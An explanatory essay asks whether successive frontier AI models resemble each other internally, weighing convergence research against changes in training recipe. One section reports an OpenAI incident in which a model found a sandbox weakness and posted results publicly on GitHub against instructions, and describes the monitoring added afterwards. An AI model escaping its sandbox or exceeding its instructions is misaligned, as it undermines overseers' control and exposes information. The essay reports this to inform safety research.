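# Do successive frontier AI models differ by more than scale?

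## What a model generation is and what can change between two of them

Researchers have found that large neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. Does it follow that the next frontier model will be similar enough to the last one that what people learn about one will hold for the other?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. A generation is a main release that a developer presents as the successor to an earlier one, as Google did with Gemma 3 after Gemma 2. Larger and smaller versions released together belong to the same generation. Between generations, a developer can change the scale of the training run, meaning the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training text and the computing power. The developer can also change the recipe, which is everything else that goes into making the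 model: its architecture, the mixture of data, the training objectives and the later stages of training. Most of the evidence that models grow alike is about scale, but new generations usually change the recipe too, and the disagreement starts with those changes.

### Making a frontier language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. UT Austin's lecture slides *How models are made* describe the difference between two vectors as a direction with meaning. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each made of many simple units loosely modelled on neurons. The model's weights are the strengths of the connections between units. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and together they form the model's representation of that input at that layer.

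Training adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, and useful representations like these emerge without anyone writing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an image model whose first layers detect edges and whose deeper layers combine edges into faces. Most leading models are transformers, which use an "attention" mechanism to draw on the most relevant parts of the text when processing each token.

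The first and most expensive stage is pretraining. Developers collect and filter an enormous body of text and train the model to predict each next token, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which only continues text. If it is given a question, it may carry on with the questioner's story instead of answering. An explainer from the University of New Mexico compares the base and assistant versions of one small model and explains that the base model behaves this way because it has never had any training that marks the text as a conversation.

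Post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the kinds that earned a reward more likely. The reward may come from human preferences, or from an automatic check when the answer can be verified, as in mathematics and programming.

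Actual recipes have more steps than this. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which covers an openly documented model, lists six: pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens, a "mid-training" stage, an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a similar sequence, but with separate post-training for a "Think" and an "Instruct" model. Teams also disagree about how to organise the last stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports training a separate specialist for each domain and then merging the specialists' weights, partly because different teams could work on different clusters. It describes post-training as eliciting, refining and adding capabilities. Eliciting an ability that the base model already has could leave most of the model's internal machinery unchanged, while adding a new one presumably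 could not.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has a router that sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese MoE model, has 671 billion parameters in total and uses 37 billion of them for each token (Raschka, 2025, *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*). Developers also train some models, called reasoning models, to write out long working before they answer. They usually do this by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked. DeepSeek R1, built on V3, was an early and influential example.

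Reasoning models are part of a wider shift in where progress comes from. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. So model size, which the convergence findings mostly concern, has accounted for a smaller share of the gains.

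### Which two models?

Claims that "models are becoming alike" can refer to different kinds of model pairs, and evidence about one kind does not necessarily apply to another.

A size ladder is a set of models of different sizes that share nearly the same recipe. The Qwen3 family, for example, includes six dense models that run from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Comparing the small ones with the large ones is about as close as an outsider can get to isolating the effect of scale. The family also has two mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, so the step up to the largest, at 235 billion parameters, changes the architecture as well. A trend along a ladder can be excellent evidence about scale, but it doesn't show what the next generation will be like, because a new generation changes the recipe too.

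Two rival models of the same date are close to the reverse case. Mistral Small 3.1, with 24 billion parameters, came out shortly after the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 in March 2025. They are similar in size but differ in recipe. Five out of every six attention layers in Gemma 3 can attend to only the nearest 1,024 tokens, while Mistral's model, as Raschka reads its configuration, has no such restriction. If a pair like this turned out to be alike inside, that would suggest that models can resemble each other despite at least some differences in recipe. The evidence might be weak, though, because rivals may share most of the recipe that matters. Contemporaries train on overlapping public text and borrow each other's published methods, and Raschka finds even GPT-2, from 2019, structurally similar to the large open models of 2024 and 2025. Comparing two rivals also can't cover whatever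 their successors will introduce.

The relevant comparison for the opening question is between a model and its own successor, where scale and recipe usually change together. How much of the earlier model's weights the successor reuses varies widely. Solar Open 2, a Korean MoE model with 250 billion parameters, took only about 2.3% of its starting weights, under 6 billion parameters, from Solar Open 1 and started the rest afresh. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the reused weights as the portion that survives the change of architecture. Any deep resemblance between the two models would therefore have to come mostly from similar data and methods, or from a general tendency of large models to become alike. DeepSeek R1, by contrast, was trained from the V3 base model, so much of its resemblance to V3 is inherited. An outsider cannot work out from a version number how much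 of the earlier model was reused.

Convergence means that the representations of separately trained models grow more similar, while continuity means that a model resembles its own successor. Convergence is a reason to expect continuity only if whatever causes convergence still operates when the training recipe changes.

### Alike in what?

Two models can be alike in their representations, in their mechanisms (the internal computations that turn representations into an output) or in their behaviour. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways to measure similarity in activations and in outputs. It points out that two models with different outputs must have different representations at some layer, unless the final output layer accounts for the whole difference, but that two models with the same outputs may still differ internally. The outputs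 may also match only on the inputs tested.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that avoids this last worry. It compares two tiny networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so a single picture shows a network's output for every possible input. Both networks draw the same skull, but one came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other was trained by gradient descent, the standard method. Each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture, which shows how each network builds up the image. The evolved network came close to having one reusable component for each regularity in the image, while the conventionally trained one split the same information into disconnected and partly redundant pieces. Two networks can therefore behave identically and still work very differently inside.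 This is a toy example, though, and no frontier developer trains models the way Picbreeder did, so it doesn't show that such differences are common.

There is a more general result for a class of models that includes ordinary language models. In these, the final representation of an input $x$ is a vector $f(x)$, each possible answer $y$ has its own vector $g(y)$, and the probability of an answer is

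$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(f(x) \cdot g(y)\big).$$

If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors are varied enough, then one model's representations are a linear transformation of the other's, such as a rotation or a stretch. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved that nearly equal probabilities do not imply nearly equal representations. The construction shuffles the answers' positions in the space and moves the inputs along with them. When the answer vectors are long, the model is almost certain of its top choice, so which answers are neighbours hardly affects the probabilities. In the paper's simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 cut the divergence between the two models' outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the correlation between their representations stayed at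 about 0.001.

Something similar happened when Nielsen and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice in the ordinary way. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but one placed trucks between automobiles and ships, while the other placed them between automobiles and horses. The networks had only two dimensions in which to arrange ten classes, which makes odd neighbours more likely than in a large model. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks were more alike, which is some evidence for convergence.

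Two models' representations can be similar by one test and different by another. Language models encode numbers with periodic patterns, repeating every 2, 5 and 10. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found these patterns in every kind of model they examined, including an LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM on identical data and tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from each model's representations. It did so with high accuracy for the transformer but no better than chance for the LSTM. The LSTM's periodic signal was stronger than the transformer's, but other variation in its representations obscured it.

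Mechanisms are even harder to compare, because researchers first have to work out what computation each model performs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and reported that some networks add angles while others add vectors, which would be two mechanisms for the same behaviour. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reanalysed networks of this kind, including two of the original ones, by studying groups of neurons instead of one neuron at a time. Both original networks showed the same disc-shaped arrangement, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation, and they concluded that the two designs implement the same algorithm. Whether two models are judged to compute in the same way can therefore depend on the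 method of analysis, even for networks small enough to analyse completely.

Conversely, two models can behave differently even though their internals are mostly the same. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They used a crosscoder, which learns one common dictionary of features for the activations of two models. Of 73,728 features at a middle layer, 62,373 were about equally important in both versions and only 134 were specific to the chat model. These included features for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. When the researchers artificially strengthened one of the refusal features, the chat model began its reply to a question about making cheese by declining to give instructions.

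"Shared" is a somewhat generous label, since only 61% of the shared features pointed in nearly the same direction in both versions. The count also depends on the tool. An earlier kind of crosscoder assigned 3,176 features to the chat model alone, but about two thirds of those turned out to be in the base model too. Overall, though, a small internal change can accompany a large change in behavior. This is awkward for safety because a high overall similarity score could easily hide such a change.

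### Why resemblance matters for safety

Developers study one model, correct what they find, and reuse part of that work when they build and test the next. Tests, monitoring systems and knowledge of typical failures stay useful only as far as the new model resembles the old one in the relevant respect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which a new model behaved differently from its predecessors. Earlier models that ran into the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they work, would stop and return to the user. A new internal model, trained to work alone for long periods, often kept trying. In one evaluation it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its results publicly on GitHub, although its instructions were to post them only to Slack. The company's existing pre-deployment tests had not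 captured this kind of failure. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited internal access. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should release models in steps and watch them closely in use.

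## The case that large models converge, so the next will resemble the last

The main reason to expect the next model to resemble the last is that large models may be converging. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks with different architectures, objectives and training data are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph of an apple and a sentence about the same apple are both shadows in this sense, and a network that becomes good enough at predicting either kind would represent the apple in roughly the same way. If this is right, changes to architecture, objective or training data matter less than they might seem to, because the new model would still approach the same representation as the old one.

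### Measuring likeness

Researchers can compare two models by giving both the same inputs and checking whether inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. Comparing the activations themselves number by number makes no sense, because the models may have different numbers of units, in no common order.

Huh and colleagues mostly used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each of $n$ inputs, take the $k$ other inputs whose representations lie closest to it in model A, and call that set $S_A(i)$. Do the same in model B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

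$$m_{\mathrm{NN}}(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_A(i)\cap S_B(i)|}{k}.$$

Suppose there are five inputs, the words cat, dog, horse, car and truck, and each model represents a word by a single number. Model A places the horse near the other animals, while model B places it among the means of transport. With two neighbours for each word:

| Word | Position in A | Position in B | Neighbours in A | Neighbours in B | Share in common |
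|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | dog, horse | dog, car | 1/2 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | cat, horse | cat, car | 1/2 |
| horse | 3 | 6 | dog, cat | car, truck | 0 |
| car | 7 | 5 | truck, horse | horse, truck | 1 |
| truck | 9 | 8 | car, horse | horse, car | 1 |

The average is 0.6, barely better than the 0.5 expected from picking two neighbours at random from the four other words. With ten neighbours and a thousand inputs, chance gives only about 0.01, so a score much lower than 0.6 can be meaningful.

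Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes every pair of inputs into account, including pairs that are far apart. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, with one row per input and each column shifted so that it averages zero. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each model also yields a table of how similar every input is to every other, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly stretching either model's representations leaves it unchanged. For the five words it comes to $46^2/(60\times 46)\approx 0.77$. The two models agree on the broad layout, with cat and dog at one end and the vehicles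 towards the other, and CKA gives that a lot of weight.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks. To test it, they trained ten networks of the same design from different random starting values. Each layer of one network ought to be most similar to the layer in the same position in another, and CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time. Linear regression did so 45.4% of the time, and several versions of an older method, canonical correlation analysis, did so at most 15.1% of the time. Kornblith and colleagues also found that wider networks were more alike, and that networks trained on different sets of photographs had similar early layers but different later ones.

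Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict for their purpose, because it hardly matters whether two models agree on exactly how different an orange is from Bill Gates. Gröger and colleagues (2026) challenge the measurements on technical grounds in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

### What the 2024 paper found

The first experiment compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, with ten neighbours per photograph. Huh and colleagues also tested each model on 19 classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached 80% of the best score. Models that solved more tasks were more like one another than models that solved fewer.

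Sixty-one of the 78 models were ResNets, an older family of image networks, in only two sizes. Most of these differed mainly in their training images, some of which were synthetic. So the result is more about capability than size, and part of it may be that networks trained on unusual images both perform poorly and resemble other networks less. Still, the capable models resembled each other despite differing in architecture and training objective.

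The second experiment compared language models with vision models, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) processed the captions, and vision models processed the images. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. The highest score was 0.16, meaning that an average of about 1.6 of the ten neighbours were the same. Random matching would give about 0.01, though Huh and colleagues took the best-matching pair of layers each time, which raises that baseline somewhat. They leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

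Longer captions raised the score, which suggests that some of the gap comes from what captions leave out. CLIP, a vision model trained on images together with text, matched the language models better than the other vision models did. Fine-tuning it on image classification weakened that match, so in this one case a later stage of training made a vision model less similar to the language models.

Huh and colleagues also draw on experiments that join the first layers of one network to the last layers of another, with a simple learned mapping in between. If the joined network works well, the two original networks must represent inputs in compatible ways at that point. Lenc and Vedaldi did this in 2015 with one network trained on objects and another trained on scenes. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reported that such a mapping preserved planning ability across several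 pairs of world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change. How well the mapping worked depended partly on the architecture.

### Why convergence should continue

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures towards a shared representation. One is the number of tasks. Each task a model must perform rules out some representations, so fewer are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten. Predicting text from the whole internet amounts to an enormous number of tasks.

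Greater capacity is another reason to expect models to converge. If a best representation exists, two small networks may be unable to express it and may settle on different approximations. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express it. The argument holds only if different training objectives have similar optima, a condition that Huh and colleagues state but can't guarantee for objectives not yet invented.

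The third pressure is a bias towards simplicity. Deep networks tend to find simple solutions even without an explicit penalty for complexity, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to strengthen with size. That would push very large networks towards similar solutions, even though they could fit the same data in many ways.

They also give a proof for an idealised world. The world is a sequence of discrete events, and every event $z$ has exactly one picture and exactly one description. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. At the optimum, the inner product of two representations equals a quantity called pointwise mutual information, up to a constant $c$:

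$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c.$$

The right-hand side measures how much more often two observations occur together than they would by chance. Each picture and each description corresponds to exactly one event, so pictures and descriptions have the same co-occurrence statistics. A network trained only on pictures therefore learns the same similarities as one trained only on descriptions. Huh and colleagues illustrated this with real data by deriving one map of colours from how often pixel colours occur near each other in photographs, and others from language models. The maps looked roughly alike and resembled the layout of human colour perception.

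Real observations lose some information. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example that Huh and colleagues credit to a reviewer. They suggest that models can therefore converge only to the extent that their inputs share information. They also limit the hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks, since a specialised system might do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

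### From convergence to the next model

Huh and colleagues wrote that one might expect "the next generation of bigger, better models" to be "even more aligned with each other". This is a prediction about contemporaries, and it doesn't automatically apply to a model and its own successor. In the experiments by Kornblith and colleagues, for instance, networks were generally more like others of the same width than like the widest network. Getting from convergence to continuity takes a longer argument:

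1. As models become larger and more capable, their representations grow more alike.
2. They grow alike because they are all approaching the same point.
3. The world fixes that point, and the recipe does not. (This is the step that does the work.)
4. The next frontier model will be larger and more capable than the current one, so it will be at least as close to the point.
5. Two models that are close to the same point are close to each other, so the successor's representations will resemble its predecessor's.
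6. What people have learned about the predecessor, including what they have learned about its safety, will therefore mostly hold for the successor.

Without step 3, each recipe could have its own point of convergence. Models made by one recipe would grow more alike with size, as observed, but the next model, made by a new recipe, would still converge to a different point. So even a clean trend across models of increasing size made by one recipe can't show whether the next model will resemble the last.

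Even in the idealised proof, the optimum depends on the training objective as well as the world, because the objective's designer chooses how close together in time two events must be to count as occurring together. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers' shared preferences and the available hardware may push models towards similar designs, in which case some of the models' likeness would come from those designs.

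There is also no agreement on what models converge towards, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar representations alone can't support strong claims about the nature of reality. It offers a more modest reading, that models may converge towards a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. That shared model would depend partly on the observations, so a very different data mixture could change it. On this reading, the argument for continuity could survive, but only as long as successive models train on similar enough data.

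Step 5 is also weaker than it looks, because it guarantees that two models are similar only if both are already close to the common point. The published scores don't show that they are. If two models share fractions $a$ and $b$ of their nearest neighbours with the common point, they must share at least $a+b-1$ with each other, so 90% each guarantees 80%, but 50% each guarantees nothing. No one can measure a model's overlap with a hypothetical endpoint, but the same inequality limits it. A score of 0.16 between a language model and a vision model means that they cannot both share more than 58% of their neighbours with any common point. Two language models may well be much closer to each other, since captions omit much of what is in a picture.

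Step 6 requires models to have similar representations and to use them in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides some encouraging evidence for this. At a chosen layer, the method finds a vector for each word in the vocabulary: the change in activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later. For image classifiers, it does the same with classes. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps one model's vectors onto another's, including those for words left out of the fitting. Rotating a word's vector into an image generator changed the object in the picture. This is closer to evidence of a shared mechanism than a neighbour score is, because it concerns how the representations affect the output. However, the method covers only the final effect on words and classes, which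 two models could produce through different intermediate computations.

### Evidence from different recipes

Step 3 needs evidence from models with different recipes, and the broadest comes from Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They analysed 1,418 model instances, most of them snapshots of the same models at different points in training. For the central comparison, they trained six copies each of a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model, using different random seeds and giving all three architectures the same text in the same order. Each model had between 130 and 169 million parameters. Mamba and RWKV are alternatives to the transformer that process text by updating a running state. The researchers also included existing transformers trained on the same dataset, and the Pythia models,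 which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on a different dataset.

They then looked at the probabilities the models assigned to more than 110,000 words in natural sentences. All the models went through the same phases. Their predictions first followed how common each word is, then how often it follows the previous word, then the previous two words, and so on. From the 80th training step on, the log-probabilities from the three architectures correlated at 0.93 or higher. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions: the word's frequency, the frequency of the five-word sequence it completes, and its similarity in meaning to the context.

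This is good evidence that architecture makes little difference to how small models learn to predict text. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, because the largest model tested was a 12-billion-parameter transformer, and the Mamba and RWKV models were tiny and trained on only about 2 billion tokens. The fit of up to 98% also comes from early in training, when the predictions mostly reflect word frequency. The fit later declines, most of all in the largest Pythia models, though it stays above 50%. So the simple patterns that all the models share explain least in the models closest to the frontier. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction may be the main reason for the common phases. Nearly all language models share that part of the recipe during pretraining, but reinforcement learning adds a different objective.

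A high correlation can also hide differences. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, note that two models can rank words identically while one is far more confident than the other, and their log-probabilities would still correlate almost perfectly. They used a stricter measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the full probability distributions:

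$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{s}p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

One study compared Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, at sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The models became more alike until about step 256, as they learned word frequencies. They then grew apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, before slowly becoming more alike again. Larger models did so faster. The smallest never really did, and ended training about as far apart as they had started.

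The result for larger models fits the capacity argument well, but it has no bearing on step 3, because the recipe was the same throughout. In the middle phase, the models grew apart while every one of them was improving at prediction, which counts against the expectation that better models are always more alike. They diverged more on rare words and on content words, such as nouns and verbs, than on common function words, and on rare words they finished less alike than they began. It's speculative, but if learning to use context separated models that differed only in their seed, learning some new ability might also separate a model from its successor, at least for a time.

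In astronomy, models can be compared on different telescopes' records of the same galaxies and checked against separate estimates of the galaxies' physical properties. Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Platonic Universe*, tested eleven families of models with between roughly 10 million and tens of billions of parameters. Most had trained on ordinary images or text and very little on astronomy. Larger models were better at recovering a galaxy's mass, rate of star formation and redshift, which indicates distance. Models that recovered these properties better also had more nearest neighbours in common, even in comparisons between images and spectra, which record a galaxy's light by wavelength. Another similarity measure, CKA, mostly showed no such relationship.

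The direct effect of size was less impressive. Duraphe, Smith and colleagues had concluded in the first version of their paper that alignment generally rises with model capacity. In the expanded version, the larger model had the higher neighbour overlap in 60 of 96 comparisons, compared with 48 expected by chance.

Much of the shortfall came from DINOv3, a family of vision models in which smaller "students" learn to imitate one fixed "teacher" with 6.7 billion parameters. Only 9 of its 27 comparisons went in the expected direction. As the students grew, they became more like their teacher and less like the other families, without getting worse at recovering the properties of galaxies. This looks like a failure of step 3, because the students were converging on a target set by their training method. Borrell and colleagues caution that the DINOv3 models also differ from one another in other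 details of training, so imitation may not be the whole explanation. With DINOv3 excluded, 51 of the remaining 69 comparisons went in the expected direction, which is fairly good support for the hypothesis among models with more ordinary training.

A follow-up with some of the same researchers, *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable. The researchers examined every layer of 36 models and found significant neighbour overlap between telescopes somewhere in the network in all 139 comparisons. But larger models did not have more overlap once the researchers controlled for model family and representation width. They also trained simple predictors of redshift on the representations of one telescope's images. These explained about half of the variation in redshift among new images from the same telescope, but on the other telescope's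 images of the same galaxies, every predictor did worse than always guessing the average. Two sets of representations can therefore place the same galaxies near each other and still encode redshift in different directions. This is a warning for step 6, because a safety tool that reads a particular direction in one model could fail in the next even if the two models had high neighbour overlap.

### Natural abstractions

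John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had already argued for something like step 3 by a different route in *Alignment By Default* (2020). It starts from the observation that quite different neural networks end up with a simple internal representation of "tree", sometimes a single neuron. Accurate prediction doesn't require this. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict the forest perfectly, but no part of it would correspond to "tree" in any simple way.

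Wentworth's explanation is that most details about a tree make no difference to anything far away. The exact positions of its molecules affect the surroundings, but noise soon drowns out the effect. Only a short summary still matters at a distance, so a system with limited capacity does well to keep the summary and drop the rest. Such a summary is a natural abstraction. Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) claims that for most systems the information relevant far away is much smaller than the system itself, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn roughly the same summaries, which are also the concepts that humans use.

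This gives step 3 a reason that doesn't depend on any particular training objective, since physics determines which information survives at a distance. It seems slightly at odds with the capacity argument, because Huh and colleagues expect more capacity to bring models together, while in Wentworth's account limited capacity makes abstractions necessary. The two views are compatible as long as models remain far too small to simulate the world in detail, which Wentworth expects for the foreseeable future.

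In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader distinguished the claim that useful abstractions exist from the stronger claim that only one natural set of them exists. Competing schools within a science seem to count against the stronger claim. Another reader described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress against a third island that may be imaginary. They find Western maps as baffling as Western anthropologists found their methods. Both groups are human and sail on the same sea, but their different tools and tasks give them different concepts.

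Wentworth replies to such worries that natural abstractions are approximately discrete. People on an equatorial island may never form a concept of snow, but if two people have one, it will be the same concept, not two slightly different ones. This is a more limited form of continuity than step 5 describes. A new recipe could change which concepts a model has, but the concepts it shares with its predecessor would keep their meaning.

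For safety, the important question is whether human values are among the shared concepts. In 2020 Wentworth put the chance at about 70% that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would contain a simple representation of human values. He put the chance of AI ending up aligned this way without special effort at only about 10%, because a system can represent human values without acting on them. He also thought a way to translate such a representation from one system to its successors would be useful. The 2021 project aimed to build a tool that could help with this, which Wentworth described as an ["abstraction thermometer"] that would identify the abstractions in an environment and write them in a standard format. Even if the concept carried over, as this optimistic view holds, researchers would have to find it again in each new model because its location would change.

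## The case that a changed recipe breaks the inference

The argument for continuity needs the world, rather than the recipe, to fix the point that large models approach. Someone can doubt this without disputing any of the measurements. The argument below combines points from several papers and forum debates, none of which sets it out in full:

1. Studies of convergence mostly compare models of different sizes, or models from roughly the same period.
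2. A new generation usually changes scale and recipe together.
3. Likeness across sizes or between contemporaries doesn't show how far a change of recipe moves the point that models approach.
4. So these studies leave open how far the next model will move from its predecessor.

Premise 2 used to matter less. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of scaling up pretraining. Much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from doing roughly the same thing at a million times the scale. Since then, the emphasis has shifted to post-training, and a successor may not even need a larger training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that GPT-5 probably took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training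 a smaller model. Taken literally, a trend in scale would put such a successor further from the common point than the model it replaced.

### A two-year example

Suppose there are four pictures: a red apple, a green apple, a red car and a green car. We describe each model with two numbers, one for how strongly it separates the pictures by colour and one for how strongly it separates them by kind of object. Raw activations wouldn't work here, because measures such as CKA ignore rotations. All the numbers in this example are invented.

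In the first year, every lab's model sits at (1, 0) and sorts the pictures purely by colour. In the second year, every lab adopts the same new recipe, and every model sits at (0, 1) and sorts purely by kind. The cosine similarity of two models $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Rival models have a similarity of 1 in both years, but each model's similarity to its own successor is $(1\times 0+0\times 1)/(1\times 1)=0$. A researcher who compared only models from the same year would find perfect convergence both times and could easily miss the complete change between the two years.

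The example fails if the point of convergence is fixed. If the world itself dictates (1, 0), the new recipe leads back to (1, 0), and every successor matches its predecessor. There are also cases in between:

| What the new recipe does | Rivals, year 1 | Rivals, year 2 | A model and its successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the point by 90 degrees | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Moves the point by 30 degrees | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
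| Leaves the point where it was | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Comparisons between rivals come out the same in all three rows, so they can't tell a researcher which row describes the real world.

Real models don't reach their point of convergence exactly. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the points that the two recipes lead to, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the distances that still separate a model $m_1$ and its successor $m_2$ from those points. Then

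$$d(c_1,c_2)-e_1-e_2\;\le\; d(m_1,m_2)\;\le\; d(c_1,c_2)+e_1+e_2.$$

Convergence with scale means that $e_1$ and $e_2$ shrink. If the point is fixed, $d(c_1,c_2)$ is zero and convergence is enough for the optimist's argument. For example, if two labs' models start 20 degrees either side of the point and finish 5 degrees either side, no model from one year can be more than 25 degrees from any model from the other. If the point moves, more scale only brings the gap between a model and its successor closer to the distance the point has moved, so we still need to know what the recipe does, even if convergence is stronger.

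*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* contains a small real case that somewhat resembles this. World models built on two vision transformers grew more alike during training, and as a group they diverged from one built on an older ResNet. The researchers measured progress towards a reference model chosen for its performance, which was also a vision transformer. So the result may mostly show that transformers resemble other transformers, but someone who doubts a fixed point would predict roughly that.

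### A weak version and a strong version

The weak version of the argument is that evidence about scale is not enough to show that the next model will resemble the last. This follows from the premises and would be true even if every successor were nearly identical to its predecessor. It is a reason to compare models with their successors, but it doesn't indicate what those comparisons will find.

The strong version of this argument is that people should expect large internal changes. That requires a further premise, that the changes developers actually make to the recipe affect the representations or mechanisms in question enough to matter. A lack of evidence for continuity doesn't establish that premise.

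Some recent work supports the extra premise. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models that read text from left to right with the encoder of FLAN-T5, in which each token can also draw on later ones. Measured by CKA, the three were consistently more similar to one another than to the encoder, and architecture type predicted similarity better than developer or data source did. However, the nearest-neighbour measure did not separate the two groups, and the study covered only four models. The models also differ in training objective, so architecture may not be the only cause.

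*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared transformer architecture and the shared statistics of language, rather than to a common model of reality. If that is right, a recipe that changes the architecture or the language statistics could change what models converge on.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) treats measures of similarity as stricter or looser criteria and asks which ones separately trained models will reliably meet. It proves that which criteria they meet depends on the training procedure in one simple model, a linear autoencoder, and on the objective in another, a contrastive learner with finitely many states. Huh and colleagues' proof also concerned a contrastive learner. Neither of the paper's results shows how large a change to expect in a frontier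 model, and the paper leaves global convergence an open question.

There are other reasons to doubt the strong version. A successor trained from its predecessor's weights inherits much of what was in them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also estimates that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, so this stage might leave most of the model's internals unchanged. This is only suggestive, since a small amount of information in the right place can change behaviour a lot, as with the few chat-specific features in Gemma 2.

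The weak version seems clearly right. Whether the strong version holds depends on how the recipe changed, and it isn't justified as a general claim about "the next generation."

### Convergence across recipes

The best objection is that premise 1 understates the evidence. Huh and colleagues claimed that representations converge as resources grow "regardless of other modeling choices", and much of the work they cite varies the recipe. Bansal and colleagues joined parts of networks trained with and without human labels and found that the two kinds align closely. Moschella and colleagues made an encoder trained on one language, such as English, work with a decoder trained on another, such as French, without training any layer to translate between them. Dravid and colleagues found individual neurons that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. *Representation Alignment Rests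 on Linear Structure* calls the evidence for convergence across architectures and kinds of data "overwhelming".

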